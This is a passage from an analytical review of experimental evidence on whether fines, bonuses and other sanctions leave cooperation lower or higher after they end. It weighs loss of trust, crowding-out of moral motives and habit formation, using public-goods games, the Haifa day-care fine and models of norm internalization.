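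This can't be the full explanation, because the averages differ by 1.48 points before any adjustment. If groups varied as much as they did in the translation experiment, that difference is roughly twice its standard error, which is on the border of statistical significance. The result also depends heavily on the control groups, of which there were only 12. They contributed 53 percent of their points in rounds 6 to 10, compared with the roughly 32 percent expected from the average pattern in the 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West pooled. The formerly sanctioned groups contributed 39 percent, which is closer to that average. Unusually cooperative control groups make real harm easier to detect, but they can also make harm appear where there is none.

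The harm did not reappear in the translation experiment. The table shows the average hours per day that people gave to the group project.

| | Week 1 (no sanction) | Week 2 (fine, bonus or appeal) | Week 3 (no fine or bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3.89 | 5.96 | 2.63 |
| Bonus | 5.00 | 6.12 | 3.50 |
| Fine and bonus combined | 4.45 | 6.04 | 3.07 |
| Moral appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 |
| Control | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 |

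In the third week, groups whose fine or bonus had been withdrawn gave 3.07 hours, almost the same as the control groups' 3.03. The retained share is 0.04 divided by 1.46, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues call this result anomalous, but they count the experiment as partial support for their prediction of harm because sanctioned groups ended below their own starting level of 4.45. However, the control groups, which never had a sanction, fell further over the same three weeks, from 4.89 to 3.03.

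The case for harm is slightly stronger for fines alone, since those groups ended at 2.63. But they also started lowest, and they fell by 1.26 hours from the first week to the third, less than the control groups' 1.86.

### Why lower trust might not reduce contributions

Trust could fall without any visible change in cooperation because most people only partly match what they expect others to do. On Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates, a player who expects others to give 2 tokens less reduces their own contribution by 0.85 tokens. Pessimists also revise their expectations when they see what the others actually give. With the same estimates, the gap in contributions between a distrustful group and a control group shrinks by about a quarter each round, and falls below 0.1 tokens by the ninth. (If people matched their expectations exactly, the gap would hardly shrink at all, and distrust could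 keep itself going.)

Harm from distrust should therefore be largest straight after the sanction ends. In the experiment by Bruttel and Friehe, groups that had temporarily had a higher return or cheaper punishment eventually trended below the control. But both kinds of group were above the control in round 11, when distrust should have hurt most, and any shortfall came later.

Participants who had played with cheap punishment were optimistic, which doesn't fit the argument either. Punishment was still available to these groups at the higher price, but they used it less than control groups that faced the same price. Bruttel and Friehe suggest that the decline in these groups occurred because free riders had less to fear. The difference in punishment could have been due to chance.

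It isn't clear that these groups ended up worse off. From rounds 11–15 to rounds 16–20, contributions fell in most of the groups that had lost an incentive, while they held steady or rose in most control groups. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for the higher return and 0.002 for cheap punishment). But a group that starts above the control group has to fall just to return to the control group's level.

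Nobody has reliably shown that the loss of trust leaves cooperation lower than it would have been without a sanction. Mulder and colleagues found harm where trust started high, Chen and colleagues found it in one of two experiments, and Mizuno and Shimizu found none. The argument may hold mainly for groups that were already cooperating well when the fine began.

### Appealing to people instead

If fines cause trouble by giving people an outside reason to cooperate, an appeal to their better nature should avoid it. In the translation experiment, the supervisor's email explained the dilemma, stressed that group work was important and expressed confidence that members would not be selfish. Contributions rose to 6.28 hours, about as high as under a fine or bonus, and were still 5.01 hours the following week. The retained share is 1.98 divided by 1.70, or 1.16, so the whole effect seems to have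 lasted.

The figure is imprecise because it comes from eight groups that received the appeal and eight that did not. The difference of almost two hours in the third week was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the appeal groups had already contributed slightly more in the first week, before the email arrived.

The comparison with fines is also uneven, since nobody withdrew the emailed appeal. Management announced the end of the fine or bonus, but participants who had read the email could still remember it and had no reason to think it no longer applied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also consider whether participants were simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They reply that a fine for the lowest contributor makes those wishes even plainer, yet it did not raise contributions any more than the email did.

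Trust may explain why the appeal's effect lasted. Groups that reported more trust at the end of the second week contributed more in the third, and once Chen and colleagues took trust into account, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They describe trust as the link between the appeal and lasting cooperation. This analysis can't show that distrust caused harm after fines, because sanctioned groups contributed as much as control groups in the third week. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that also link contributions after removal to trust in fellow players.

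The effects of appeals don't always last this well. In the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, contributions in the groups that could only send messages fell by almost half once the messages stopped. The messages came from other players, who had something to gain from being believed, and players could see in every round whether the senders were contributing.

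## The view that sanctions crowd out people's own reasons to cooperate

Crowding-out changes a person's own motive for cooperating. Someone who used to contribute because it seemed right, or because they liked helping, now contributes only to avoid a fine. People who lose trust, by contrast, contribute less because they expect less of others. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, students filled in tables showing how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. A player who had lost trust would fill in the same table as before but expect the others to give less. A player whose own motive had weakened would write down smaller contributions throughout, and so would give less than before even if they knew everybody else was cooperating.

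### A model with a moral term

Economists usually assume that incentives and moral motives simply add up, so that a fine changes the cost of free riding and leaves everything else alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, a survey of 50 experimental studies, replace this assumption with a model in which the incentive also affects the motive. Adapted to the four-player public-goods game, with a fine of *F* on each token withheld, a player's utility is

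$$U_i = \underbrace{20 - g_i + a\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4) - F\,(20-g_i)}_{\text{money}} + \underbrace{m\,g_i}_{\text{moral value of giving}}$$

The moral value of each token, *m*, equals $m_0$ when there is no fine. When there is one, it becomes

$$m = m_0\,(1 - k - hF)$$

Here *k* is the loss of moral motive caused by the mere presence of a fine, and *h* is the further loss for each unit of its size. If both are zero, the fine does not affect the moral motive, as economists usually assume. If both are negative, the fine strengthens the moral motive, an effect Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding in.

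The player contributes if $F + m > 1 - a = 0.6$. Suppose $m_0$ is 0.7 and a fine of any size halves it.

| Situation | Fine | Moral value | Sum | Contributes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine yet | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Small fine | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | No |
| Large fine | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Fine removed, motive returns | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Fine removed, motive does not return | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |

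The small fine reduces cooperation while it is in force, but we can't infer from this what the player will do once it is gone. The large fine seems to work perfectly, and any damage to the moral motive shows only after the fine ends. In both cases, lasting harm depends on whether the moral value recovers. A purely selfish player, whose $m_0$ is zero, has no moral motive to lose, so the harm should fall on people who would have cooperated anyway.

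Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own diet. Both have eaten more pasta since moving to Italy. If they go back to potatoes and arepas when they return home, they were only responding to their surroundings, but if they keep eating pasta, their tastes have changed.

They also use a model by Hwang and Bowles to describe how a lasting change might happen. People tend to adopt values that seem common around them. Where incentives are widespread, observers mistake some generous acts for self-interested ones and underestimate how many of their neighbours are civic-minded, so fewer people adopt civic values. Most of this learning happens in youth, and its effects can last for decades, so an experiment lasting a few hours is unlikely to capture it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore treat crowding-out that outlasts an incentive in the laboratory as a clue that values have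 changed, and note that other explanations are usually possible.

### The presence of an incentive and its size

Irlenbusch and Ruchala ran an experiment that allows a rough estimate of both *k* and *h*. They had 192 German students play a public-goods game in which a selfish player would contribute 25 units even without an incentive. With no bonus, students contributed 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large one raised contributions to 53, barely above the 50 that a selfish player would contribute with that bonus.

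Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a straight line through the averages for the two bonuses. They estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 percent of the extra giving that moral motives had produced, and that each further unit of bonus added 0.31 units of contributions instead of the expected 0.42. Two points can't show whether a straight line fits, so these numbers are best read as an illustration. They also cover only the period when the bonus was in force.

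Any incentive that raises cooperation could also be crowding out people's own reasons to cooperate. The large bonus increased contributions by 16 units, and a researcher who looked only at that increase would have missed the crowding-out.

### The day-care fine

The most famous evidence for lasting crowding-out comes from a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups there for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract stated the closing time but set no penalty for lateness.

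For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted how many parents arrived late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and day care cost 1,400 shekels a month. The other four centres served as controls. At the start of week 17, the six centres posted a notice cancelling the fine, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. This study is unusual among those cited for crowding-out because the fine was actually removed.

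The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's weekly counts.

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness at least roughly doubled in all six centres and stayed at the new level after the fine ended. Measured from week 9 on, the retained share is 10.4 divided by 9.2, or about 1.1. Because the fine had made behaviour worse, this figure means that all of the harm persisted, whereas a positive retained share usually indicates a lasting improvement.

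Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that the fine turned lateness into a service with a price. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and felt they shouldn't take advantage. Once they were charged, they could buy as much extra time as they liked without guilt. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

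Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which every parent is selfish throughout. On this account, parents didn't know at first what would happen if they were late too often, and thought the centre might even expel their child. They learned from the fine that the management was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still knew this after the fine was cancelled. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which of the two explanations is right. They also suggest that one parent's lateness may encourage others to be late, because once the teacher has to stay for one parent, a second adds almost nothing to the burden.

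The weekly counts fit the selfish explanation a little better. If the fine had immediately turned lateness into something parents could buy, late pick-ups should have risen in week 5. Instead, they fell in the six centres from 7.8 in week 4 to 6.5 in week 5, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. This looks like parents testing how the centre would react, but it could also be a new norm spreading gradually as parents saw others arrive late.

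The fine's removal was also less clear-cut than it would have been in a laboratory. Managers told parents who asked about it that the fine had been a trial and that its results were being evaluated, so those parents had some reason to expect it to return. Four weeks is also a short time for punctuality to recover, although Gneezy and Rustichini point out that two or three weeks had been enough for it to decline.

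### Testing the price explanation in the laboratory

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, argue that the day-care study had confounds. They designed an experiment to separate the price explanation from six other ways a fine might crowd out moral motives. Participants accepted a contract to do a task and were paid immediately. Anyone who then broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could break it for free, some had to pay the partner a small fine out of proportion to the extra work, and others a proportionate one.

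On average, people performed equally well under all three contracts, but the fines had opposite effects on two groups. They strongly reduced performance among participants whom a separate measure classed as pro-social, meaning that they care about what others receive. They raised performance among self-interested participants by enough to make up the difference. This is consistent with the model's prediction that fines harm performance among people who have a moral motive to lose.

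In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter, so participants could no longer see it as compensating their partner. Pro-social participants complied more in this version. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that fines crowd out cooperation when people can see them as a price.

But a fine paid to the partner also compensates the partner. Someone who cared about the partner as much as before might therefore break the contract more readily than if the money went elsewhere. It is unclear how far this explains the result, since the small fine covered only part of the harm. In Haifa the fine went to the centre's owner and the teachers who stayed late got nothing, so parents there had less reason to think they were compensating the people they kept waiting.

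Kornhauser and colleagues tested fines only while they were in force. Their results make it more plausible that a fine can act as a price, but they neither confirm nor refute the day-care study's most surprising finding, that lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

### Evidence gathered while the incentive was in place

Much of the other evidence cited for lasting crowding-out has the same limitation. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran an experiment in three rural areas of Colombia in 1998. Villagers in groups of eight each decided how many months a year to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest, knowing that this would erode the soil and spoil the local water. A group earned the most if everyone spent one month. If everyone acted selfishly, each would spend six months and earn about 24 percent as much.

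After some rounds without rules, the experimenters imposed a one-month limit on some groups. Each player had a one-in-16 chance of being inspected, and a violator who was caught lost 100 points for every month over the limit. The expected penalty was 6.25 points for each extra month, which was far too weak to deter anyone on its own. If a player's seven neighbours each spent two months in the forest, the player would earn 776 points by spending eight months there and 652 by spending three. The five extra months raised earnings by 124 points and the expected penalty by only 31.

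With the limit in place, the villagers' choices moved closer to what a purely selfish player would do, and they earned less than they had without it, even though a weak penalty should have improved the outcome slightly. Groups that could talk between rounds did much better.

Cardenas and colleagues never withdrew the limit, so their experiment can't show whether the villagers' earlier restraint would have come back. It also had no comparison groups that kept playing without the limit or communication, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

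A later experiment by Cardenas with rural Colombians had the opposite result. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, villagers who faced no fine took 44 percent less of a shared resource than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have under the same fine, and a larger fine made almost no difference beyond that. Cardenas interprets this as a sign that the fine reminded people that the resource belonged to everyone. In the model's terms, *k* was negative, so the fine's mere presence strengthened the moral motive.

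Nolan (2016), in *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms*, summarizes a study by Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) in which players facing a weak sanction were more likely than a control group to describe their choice as a business decision and less likely to describe it as an ethical one. Of those who saw an ethical decision, 91 percent cooperated, compared with 39 percent of those who saw a business decision. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the sanction, because the players chose their own descriptions, and people inclined to cooperate may also be inclined to talk about ethics. Tenbrunsel and Messick observed the shift from ethical to business descriptions while the sanction was in place.

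Nolan's own experiment suggests the opposite. She gave 92 American students 10 points each and recommended that they contribute at least 7 to a group account. Some of them faced a one-point charge for giving less, described either as a fee or as a penalty. The sanction was weak here too, because a player who cut a contribution from 7 points to nothing gained 5.25 points before the charge. Students who faced the charge said they would feel guiltier about contributing little, and they disapproved more of others who did. These answers, too, are about a round in which the charge applied.

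Control can provoke resistance even when it involves no fine. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) in which one player, the agent, decided how much to produce for another, the principal. Producing cost the agent money, so a selfish agent would produce as little as possible. The principal could leave the choice to the agent or impose a minimum. Agents produced less when principals imposed a minimum, even though it ruled out only the least generous choices. When the minimum was low, principals who imposed it earned half as much as those who did not.

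Most agents said afterwards that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. They may therefore have been reacting to a particular principal's choice to control rather than trust them. That reaction wouldn't necessarily carry over to a game with someone else, or to the same game without the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld compared agents with and without a minimum, but did not impose one and then lift it.

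### When the incentive really ends

Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000) tested an incentive scheme in a public-goods game and then withdrew it. Under the scheme, participants contributed almost exactly what selfish players would have. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that after it ended, these participants gave 26 percent less than participants who had never experienced it, and they read this as consistent with a lasting change in values. But playing among people who responded only to money could also have led participants to expect less of others without changing their values.

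Helping by very young children is easier to interpret because they don't have to predict what a group will contribute. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which children under two eagerly handed an adult an object that was out of reach. After receiving a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less often. Another possible explanation is that the children had come to expect a toy and were holding out for one.

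*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports the most thorough removal experiment. In its gift-exchange game, a principal offers an agent a wage, and the agent then chooses an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort above the minimum costs the agent 7 points and earns the principal 35. A selfish agent would always choose 1, but agents tend to reward a good wage with more effort. In some phases, principals could add a fine for missing a target or a bonus for reaching it, large enough to make an effort of up to 12 worthwhile for a selfish agent. Each phase lasted ten rounds, and control groups never had incentives.

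The table shows average effort. Control figures, in brackets, come from the same rounds.

| | Before incentives | With incentives | After incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round, incentives from the start | – | 6.29 (4.51) | 1.84 (4.24) |
| New partner each round, ten rounds without incentives first | 5.26 (4.51) | 7.73 (4.24) | 2.97 (4.15) |
| Same partner throughout, ten rounds without incentives first | 12.49 (12.18) | 13.70 (14.63) | 12.55 (16.91) |

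After incentives were removed, agents who had started with them and changed partners every round put in less than half as much effort as the control group (p = 0.009). This shortfall of 2.40 was larger than the original gain of 1.78, so the retained share was about −1.3. When people had first played ten rounds without incentives, the shortfall was half as large and could have been due to chance (p = 0.20).

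Among pairs who stayed together, effort was the same after the incentives ended as before they began. Pairs in the control group steadily increased their cooperation over the same 30 rounds, and by the end they were putting in 4.36 units more (p = 0.001). This suggests that the incentives harmed cooperation even though effort did not fall below its starting level.

This is stronger evidence of lasting harm than any of the public-goods experiments provides, but most of the harm came from principals offering lower wages rather than from a change in the agents' motives. Gächter and colleagues found that after the incentives ended, wage offers were lower by about 67 points where incentives had come first and 114 where pairs stayed together. Agents responded with less effort, much as they would have anyway. Among agents who gave more than the minimum, effort still rose by roughly 3.5 to 4 units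 for every extra 100 points of wages. Gächter and colleagues describe the principals as less trusting, which fits the loss-of-trust view better than crowding-out.

Some of the harm may still be crowding-out. Agents who had started with incentives were more likely than the control group to choose the minimum, even at the same wage. Gächter and colleagues estimate that an agent offered 100 points in the middle rounds would choose the minimum about 81 percent of the time after incentives, compared with 68 percent in the control group. Among people who had first worked together without incentives, the corresponding differences were smaller or too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

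## The view that enforced cooperation becomes a habit or a norm

If a fine can weaken people's own reasons to cooperate, enforcement might also strengthen them. People who have had to contribute for long enough may continue after the penalty ends, because contributing has become a habit or because they now think it is right. If so, the retained share should stay positive even after people have noticed that free riding is no longer punished.

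### Habits, internalized norms and changed beliefs

A person with a habit of contributing does so by default, without working out whether it pays in this particular game. An internalized norm is a rule that the person values. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) call a norm internalized when people follow it as an end in itself rather than to reach other goals or avoid social sanctions. A changed belief can also raise contributions without a habit or an internalized norm, since a conditional cooperator who has seen others contribute under a sanction may expect them to contribute more and so give more.

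Psychologists make similar distinctions. According to *How we learn social norms*, people might store a new norm as a personal value, as a belief about what most people do, or as a default for uncertain situations. Once they have internalized the norm, they follow it even when others don't, and they react emotionally when someone breaks it.

All three would raise contributions just after a sanction ends, so researchers need other observations to tell them apart.

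| Observation after the sanction | Habit | Internalized norm | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to strangers who never faced the sanction | Higher if the situation feels familiar | Higher | Higher only if people expect strangers to resemble their old partners |
| Giving to someone who makes no decision | Higher if the situation feels familiar | Higher | Little or no change |
| Paying to punish selfish people | No change | Higher | No change |
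| Behaviour of people who stop and think | Smaller effect | Same effect | Same effect |
| Response when others free ride | Giving fades as people relearn | Giving continues | Giving stops |

Behaviour toward strangers is a good but inconclusive test, because people may judge strangers by the partners they have just met. The dictator game comes closer to ruling this out. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a recipient who can only accept the division, so the dictator's choice can't depend on what they expect the recipient to do.

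### How a capacity to internalize norms could evolve

Valuing cooperation for its own sake seems to put a person at a disadvantage. In the four-player game, someone who contributes on principle loses 0.6 tokens for each token given and earns less than free riders in the same group. If people who earn more have more children, people who contribute on principle should eventually die out.

Gavrilets and Richerson used computer simulations to study how such a trait could spread anyway. Individuals live in groups and decide whether to take part in a collective action and whether to punish free riders. They choose whatever gives them the highest utility, which can include the value they place on following a norm as well as their material payoff. One simple way to write this is

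$$U = \text{material payoff} + \eta\,v$$

for someone who cooperates, where *v* is the value that the norm attaches to cooperating and $\eta$ is the person's inherited capacity to internalize norms. The second term does the same work as the moral value *m* in the crowding-out model. Norms guide what individuals choose, but their material payoffs determine how well they reproduce. At the start, norms have no influence on anybody.

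NIMBioS, the research institute that announced the study, describes two kinds of collective action in the model. Groups work together against nature, for example to hunt or fend off predators, or they compete with other groups for territory or mates. The capacity to internalize norms evolved readily in both cases. It evolved more easily, and changed behaviour more, when groups promoted punishing free riders, while promoting participation alone had little effect.

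The four-player game suggests why punishment would help. If punishment takes an expected 0.7 tokens from a free rider for each token withheld, someone who contributes on principle earns 0.1 tokens more per token than someone who withholds it. The penalty stays in place if people feel obliged to punish as well as to contribute.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that the model assumes people can already learn social norms by reinforcement. The model also describes change over generations, so it can explain why humans might have a capacity to internalize norms, but it doesn't predict that ten rounds of fines will lead anyone to internalize one.

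Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, models changes within a single life. Let *y* be the amount a person thinks it right to give, *x* the amount they actually give, *X* the average that their groupmates give, and *G* the amount that an authority promotes. As *Modelling social norms* sets out the equation, the person's norm in the next period is

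$$y' = y + \alpha\,(x-y) + \beta\,(X-y) + \gamma\,(G-y)$$

People dislike acting against their own standards, so their standards move toward what they do. Their standards also move toward what their peers do, because people conform, and toward what the authority wants, because people defer to it. A sanction changes what everyone does, so it can create a norm.

The same equation shows how the norm could wear off. Suppose all three weights are 0.05 and a person initially thinks 8 tokens is the right amount. For ten rounds, an authority calls for 20 tokens and a fine ensures that everybody gives 20, so the personal norm rises to 17.6. If the authority then disappears and people give only 5 tokens, the norm falls to 9.4 after another ten rounds. Gavrilets predicts that a group's long-run behaviour depends largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values that the authority promotes.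 An authority that ends a fine but keeps asking for contributions should therefore preserve more cooperation than one that also stops asking.

### From repeated games to one-shot generosity

In the best-known experiment on habits of cooperation, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016, *Habits of Virtue*) had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

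In one condition, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated each earned about 32 units per game. A player who always defected earned about 12 if the partner responded by defecting too. In the other condition, the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, and the reward for exploiting a cooperator was higher. A defector gained 2 units immediately and risked losing only about 0.4 later. As intended, players mostly cooperated in the long games and mostly defected in the short ones.

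After about 50 rounds, everyone played several one-shot games without learning the results of one before playing the next. In a dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give another, people from the cooperative condition gave away 22.7 percent of their money, compared with 9.5 percent for people from the uncooperative condition. In a trust game, where one player can send money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to return, people from the cooperative condition returned 33.7 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for the others.

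Participants' expectations had changed as well. Those from the cooperative condition expected to get back 48 units in the trust game, and the others expected 33. But expectations about what a partner will do can't explain the difference in the dictator game. Peysakhovich and Rand also considered whether dictators gave more because they thought of the recipient as generous. They ran a second version online with 237 Americans, and told the dictators that their recipients had never taken part in the earlier games, which was true. Dictators from the cooperative condition still gave more, 27.4 percent compared with 16.5 percent.

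The evidence that this was a habit comes from a test of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Among the 65 people who missed at least one puzzle, the earlier games had a clear effect on later generosity (p = 0.01). Among the 31 who solved all three, Peysakhovich and Rand found no reliable effect (p = 0.41). They argue that the repeated games reshaped people's intuitive responses, which careful thinkers then overrode. This is plausible, but 31 people is a small sample for showing that there was no effect. They also assigned whole sessions to one condition or the other, and ran only six.

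Repeated play enforced cooperation in the first stage, because the penalty for defecting was that the partner would stop cooperating. There were no fines, and players could not pay to punish anyone. Since nobody had imposed cooperation on them, they had less reason than players under sanctions to suspect that their partners were only obeying, or to feel controlled themselves.

Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments also had no neutral group, so the difference might have arisen because the uncooperative condition made people stingier. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports that people in dictator games give up 28 percent of their possible gains on average. In both of Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, people who had learned to cooperate gave about that much or a little less, while those who had learned to defect gave far less. Comparisons across experiments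 with different participants are rough, but this one suggests that most of the effect was learned selfishness.

### Centralized punishment and later giving

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, replaced repetition with a real sanction. They recruited 516 Americans online to play ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of three. In the control condition, players chose freely whether to contribute. In the other conditions, the computer inspected each player with a probability between 5 and 20 percent, and took 1.5 points for each point an inspected player had not contributed.

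This sanction was too weak to deter a selfish player. The expected fine for each point withheld was 0.3 at the highest inspection rate and 0.075 at the lowest, while contributing a point cost 0.5 or 0.6. Yet contributions averaged 83 percent of the endowment with inspections and 46 percent without, and a 5 percent inspection rate worked as well as a 20 percent one. Players may have overestimated the risk, or they may have taken the fine to mean that they ought to contribute.

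Everyone then played a dictator game with a new partner. Those who had faced inspections gave 32.4 percent of their money, compared with 25.3 percent in the control condition (p = 0.014). Unlike the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, this experiment compares people who have experienced a sanction with people who never have. The result is evidence against crowding-out, at least when the sanction is light and the game changes afterward.

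Stagnaro and colleagues then tested whether the sanction had created a habit or a norm. In a further game, participants saw that one player had taken money from another, and they could spend some of their own to reduce the taker's earnings. The inspections had rewarded contributing, not punishing, so a habit formed under them should affect only giving. If people had come to believe that selfishness was wrong, they should also punish it more. Participants who had faced inspections spent only slightly more on punishment than the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that people had formed a habit of giving without changing their view of what was right.

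The conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on punishment runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 11 higher, which includes an effect as large as the 7-point increase in giving. In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand found that participants from the cooperative condition were more willing to punish selfishness toward others. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that the order of the tasks explains the discrepancy. Their participants punished more after inspections only if they had played the dictator game just beforehand, and Peysakhovich and Rand always had participants decide how much to give before they decided how much to punish. People who have just given little may feel hypocritical about punishing others for doing the same.

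The order of the games may also have affected giving. When the dictator game came straight after the public-goods game, people who had faced inspections gave 36.8 percent and the control group gave 25.2 percent. When the punishment game came in between, the figures were 28.1 and 25.5 percent. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but one intervening task may have been enough to remove most of the effect.

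Stagnaro and colleagues also looked for this pattern outside the laboratory, in two surveys covering 2,412 Americans. People with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in a dictator game, but confidence explained less than 1 percent of the variation in giving. The correlation may also exist simply because trusting people are both more generous and more confident in institutions.

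### Enforcing one game while leaving another free

A sanction usually covers only some of what people do. A tax authority can check wages more easily than cash income, and a manager can require attendance but not helpfulness. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2021) studies whether enforcing cooperation in one activity changes behaviour in another.

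In the working-paper version, Engl and colleagues describe an experiment with 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. Fixed groups of four played two identical public-goods games side by side for 20 rounds, with 20 points to divide in each game every round. In some groups, anyone who contributed less than the full 20 points to one of the games lost all their earnings from that game for the round. Other groups voted on the minimum contribution, and control groups played both games without a rule.

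The imposed rule worked almost perfectly where it applied, raising contributions by 11.12 points to 19.95. In the game without a rule, the same people gave 3.38 points more than the control groups did, a spillover equal to 30 percent of the direct effect. Where groups voted, the spillover was 38 percent. In two later versions, it was 7 percent with a different voting procedure and 23 percent with an imposed minimum that rose over time. Neither of these later spillovers was statistically significant over all 20 rounds.

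These percentages measure how much enforcement in one game raises cooperation in another *while the enforcement continues*, not how much cooperation remains after it ends. A person might contribute in the free game because playing the enforced game keeps reminding them of the group's interest, and stop once that reminder is gone. Even while the rule still applied in the enforced game, contributions in the free game fell from a peak of 14.5 points in round 3 to 6.9 in round 20.

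About as many people gave nothing in the free game under the imposed rule as in the control groups. The spillover came from people who would have given something anyway and now gave more.

Engl and colleagues did measure what happened after enforcement ended, but only in one-shot games. Each student played a public-goods game without any rule once before the 20 rounds and twice afterwards, first with their former partners and then with people they had never met. Students also stated what they expected others to give and filled in the kind of table that Fischbacher and Gächter had used to measure conditional cooperation. The averages below are in points out of 20.

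| | Before | After, with former partners | After, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, control groups | 11.37 | 6.95 | 8.65 |
| Contribution, imposed rule | 11.40 | 10.40 | 10.30 |
| Expected from others, control groups | 11.88 | 8.14 | 9.78 |
| Expected from others, imposed rule | 11.98 | 11.41 | 11.74 |
| Average entry in the table, control groups | 7.86 | 5.63 | 5.76 |
| Average entry in the table, imposed rule | 8.48 | 7.60 | 7.64 |

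Students who had lived under the rule gave 3.45 points more to former partners than the control groups did (p = 0.009), about 31 percent of what the rule had added while in force. They gave 1.65 points more to strangers, about 15 percent of what the rule had added, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.17). Students who had voted for their rule gave significantly more to strangers than the control groups did.

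Almost all the gap comes from a decline in the control groups. Students who had faced the imposed rule gave slightly less than at the start, while those who had spent 20 rounds without a rule gave much less. Enforcement seems to have preserved the goodwill students arrived with, without increasing it.

The tables are the most informative part. Students who had faced the rule entered larger amounts than the control groups, even for games with strangers (p = 0.011), whereas crowding-out would have made them enter smaller ones. Unfinished learning is a less convincing explanation here than in most removal experiments, because everybody had just played 20 rounds of a game in which free riding was safe. But those rounds were more pleasant for students under the rule, because their partners gave more in the free game as well.

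Students who had faced the rule also expected about 2 points more from strangers than the control groups did, and Engl and colleagues conclude that both beliefs and preferences probably contributed to the spillover. If these students matched others' contributions at the same rate as Fischbacher and Gächter's participants, their higher expectations would raise their own contributions by about 0.8 points, half of the gap in contributions with strangers. The other half could reflect a norm, a habit or chance.

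Engl and colleagues found little support for either of the more specific explanations they tested. If the rule had worked by telling people what they ought to do, it should have had more effect on people who like following rules. They measured rule-following by asking students to put 30 balls into a blue basket when a yellow one paid twice as much. Students who obeyed more often were no more affected by the rule in the public-goods game. The habit explanation predicts a larger spillover among intuitive thinkers, and they showed one when the rule was imposed, but not reliably in the other versions.

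### Following rules that nobody enforces

People often obey a rule without ever having faced a penalty for breaking it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo studied this with a deliberately pointless task. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while their starting money of 20 units fell by one unit a second. There was a red traffic light on the way, and the instructions said that the rule was to wait until it turned green. Nobody was watching, going through the red light harmed no one, and there was no fine. Waiting cost participants about half their money.

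Between 55 and 70 percent of participants waited. The share was lower, at 58 percent, when participants first had to answer questions about how waiting affected their earnings, which suggests that some of those who weren't asked these questions waited out of inattention. In a version without traffic lights, 60 percent obeyed a rule to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

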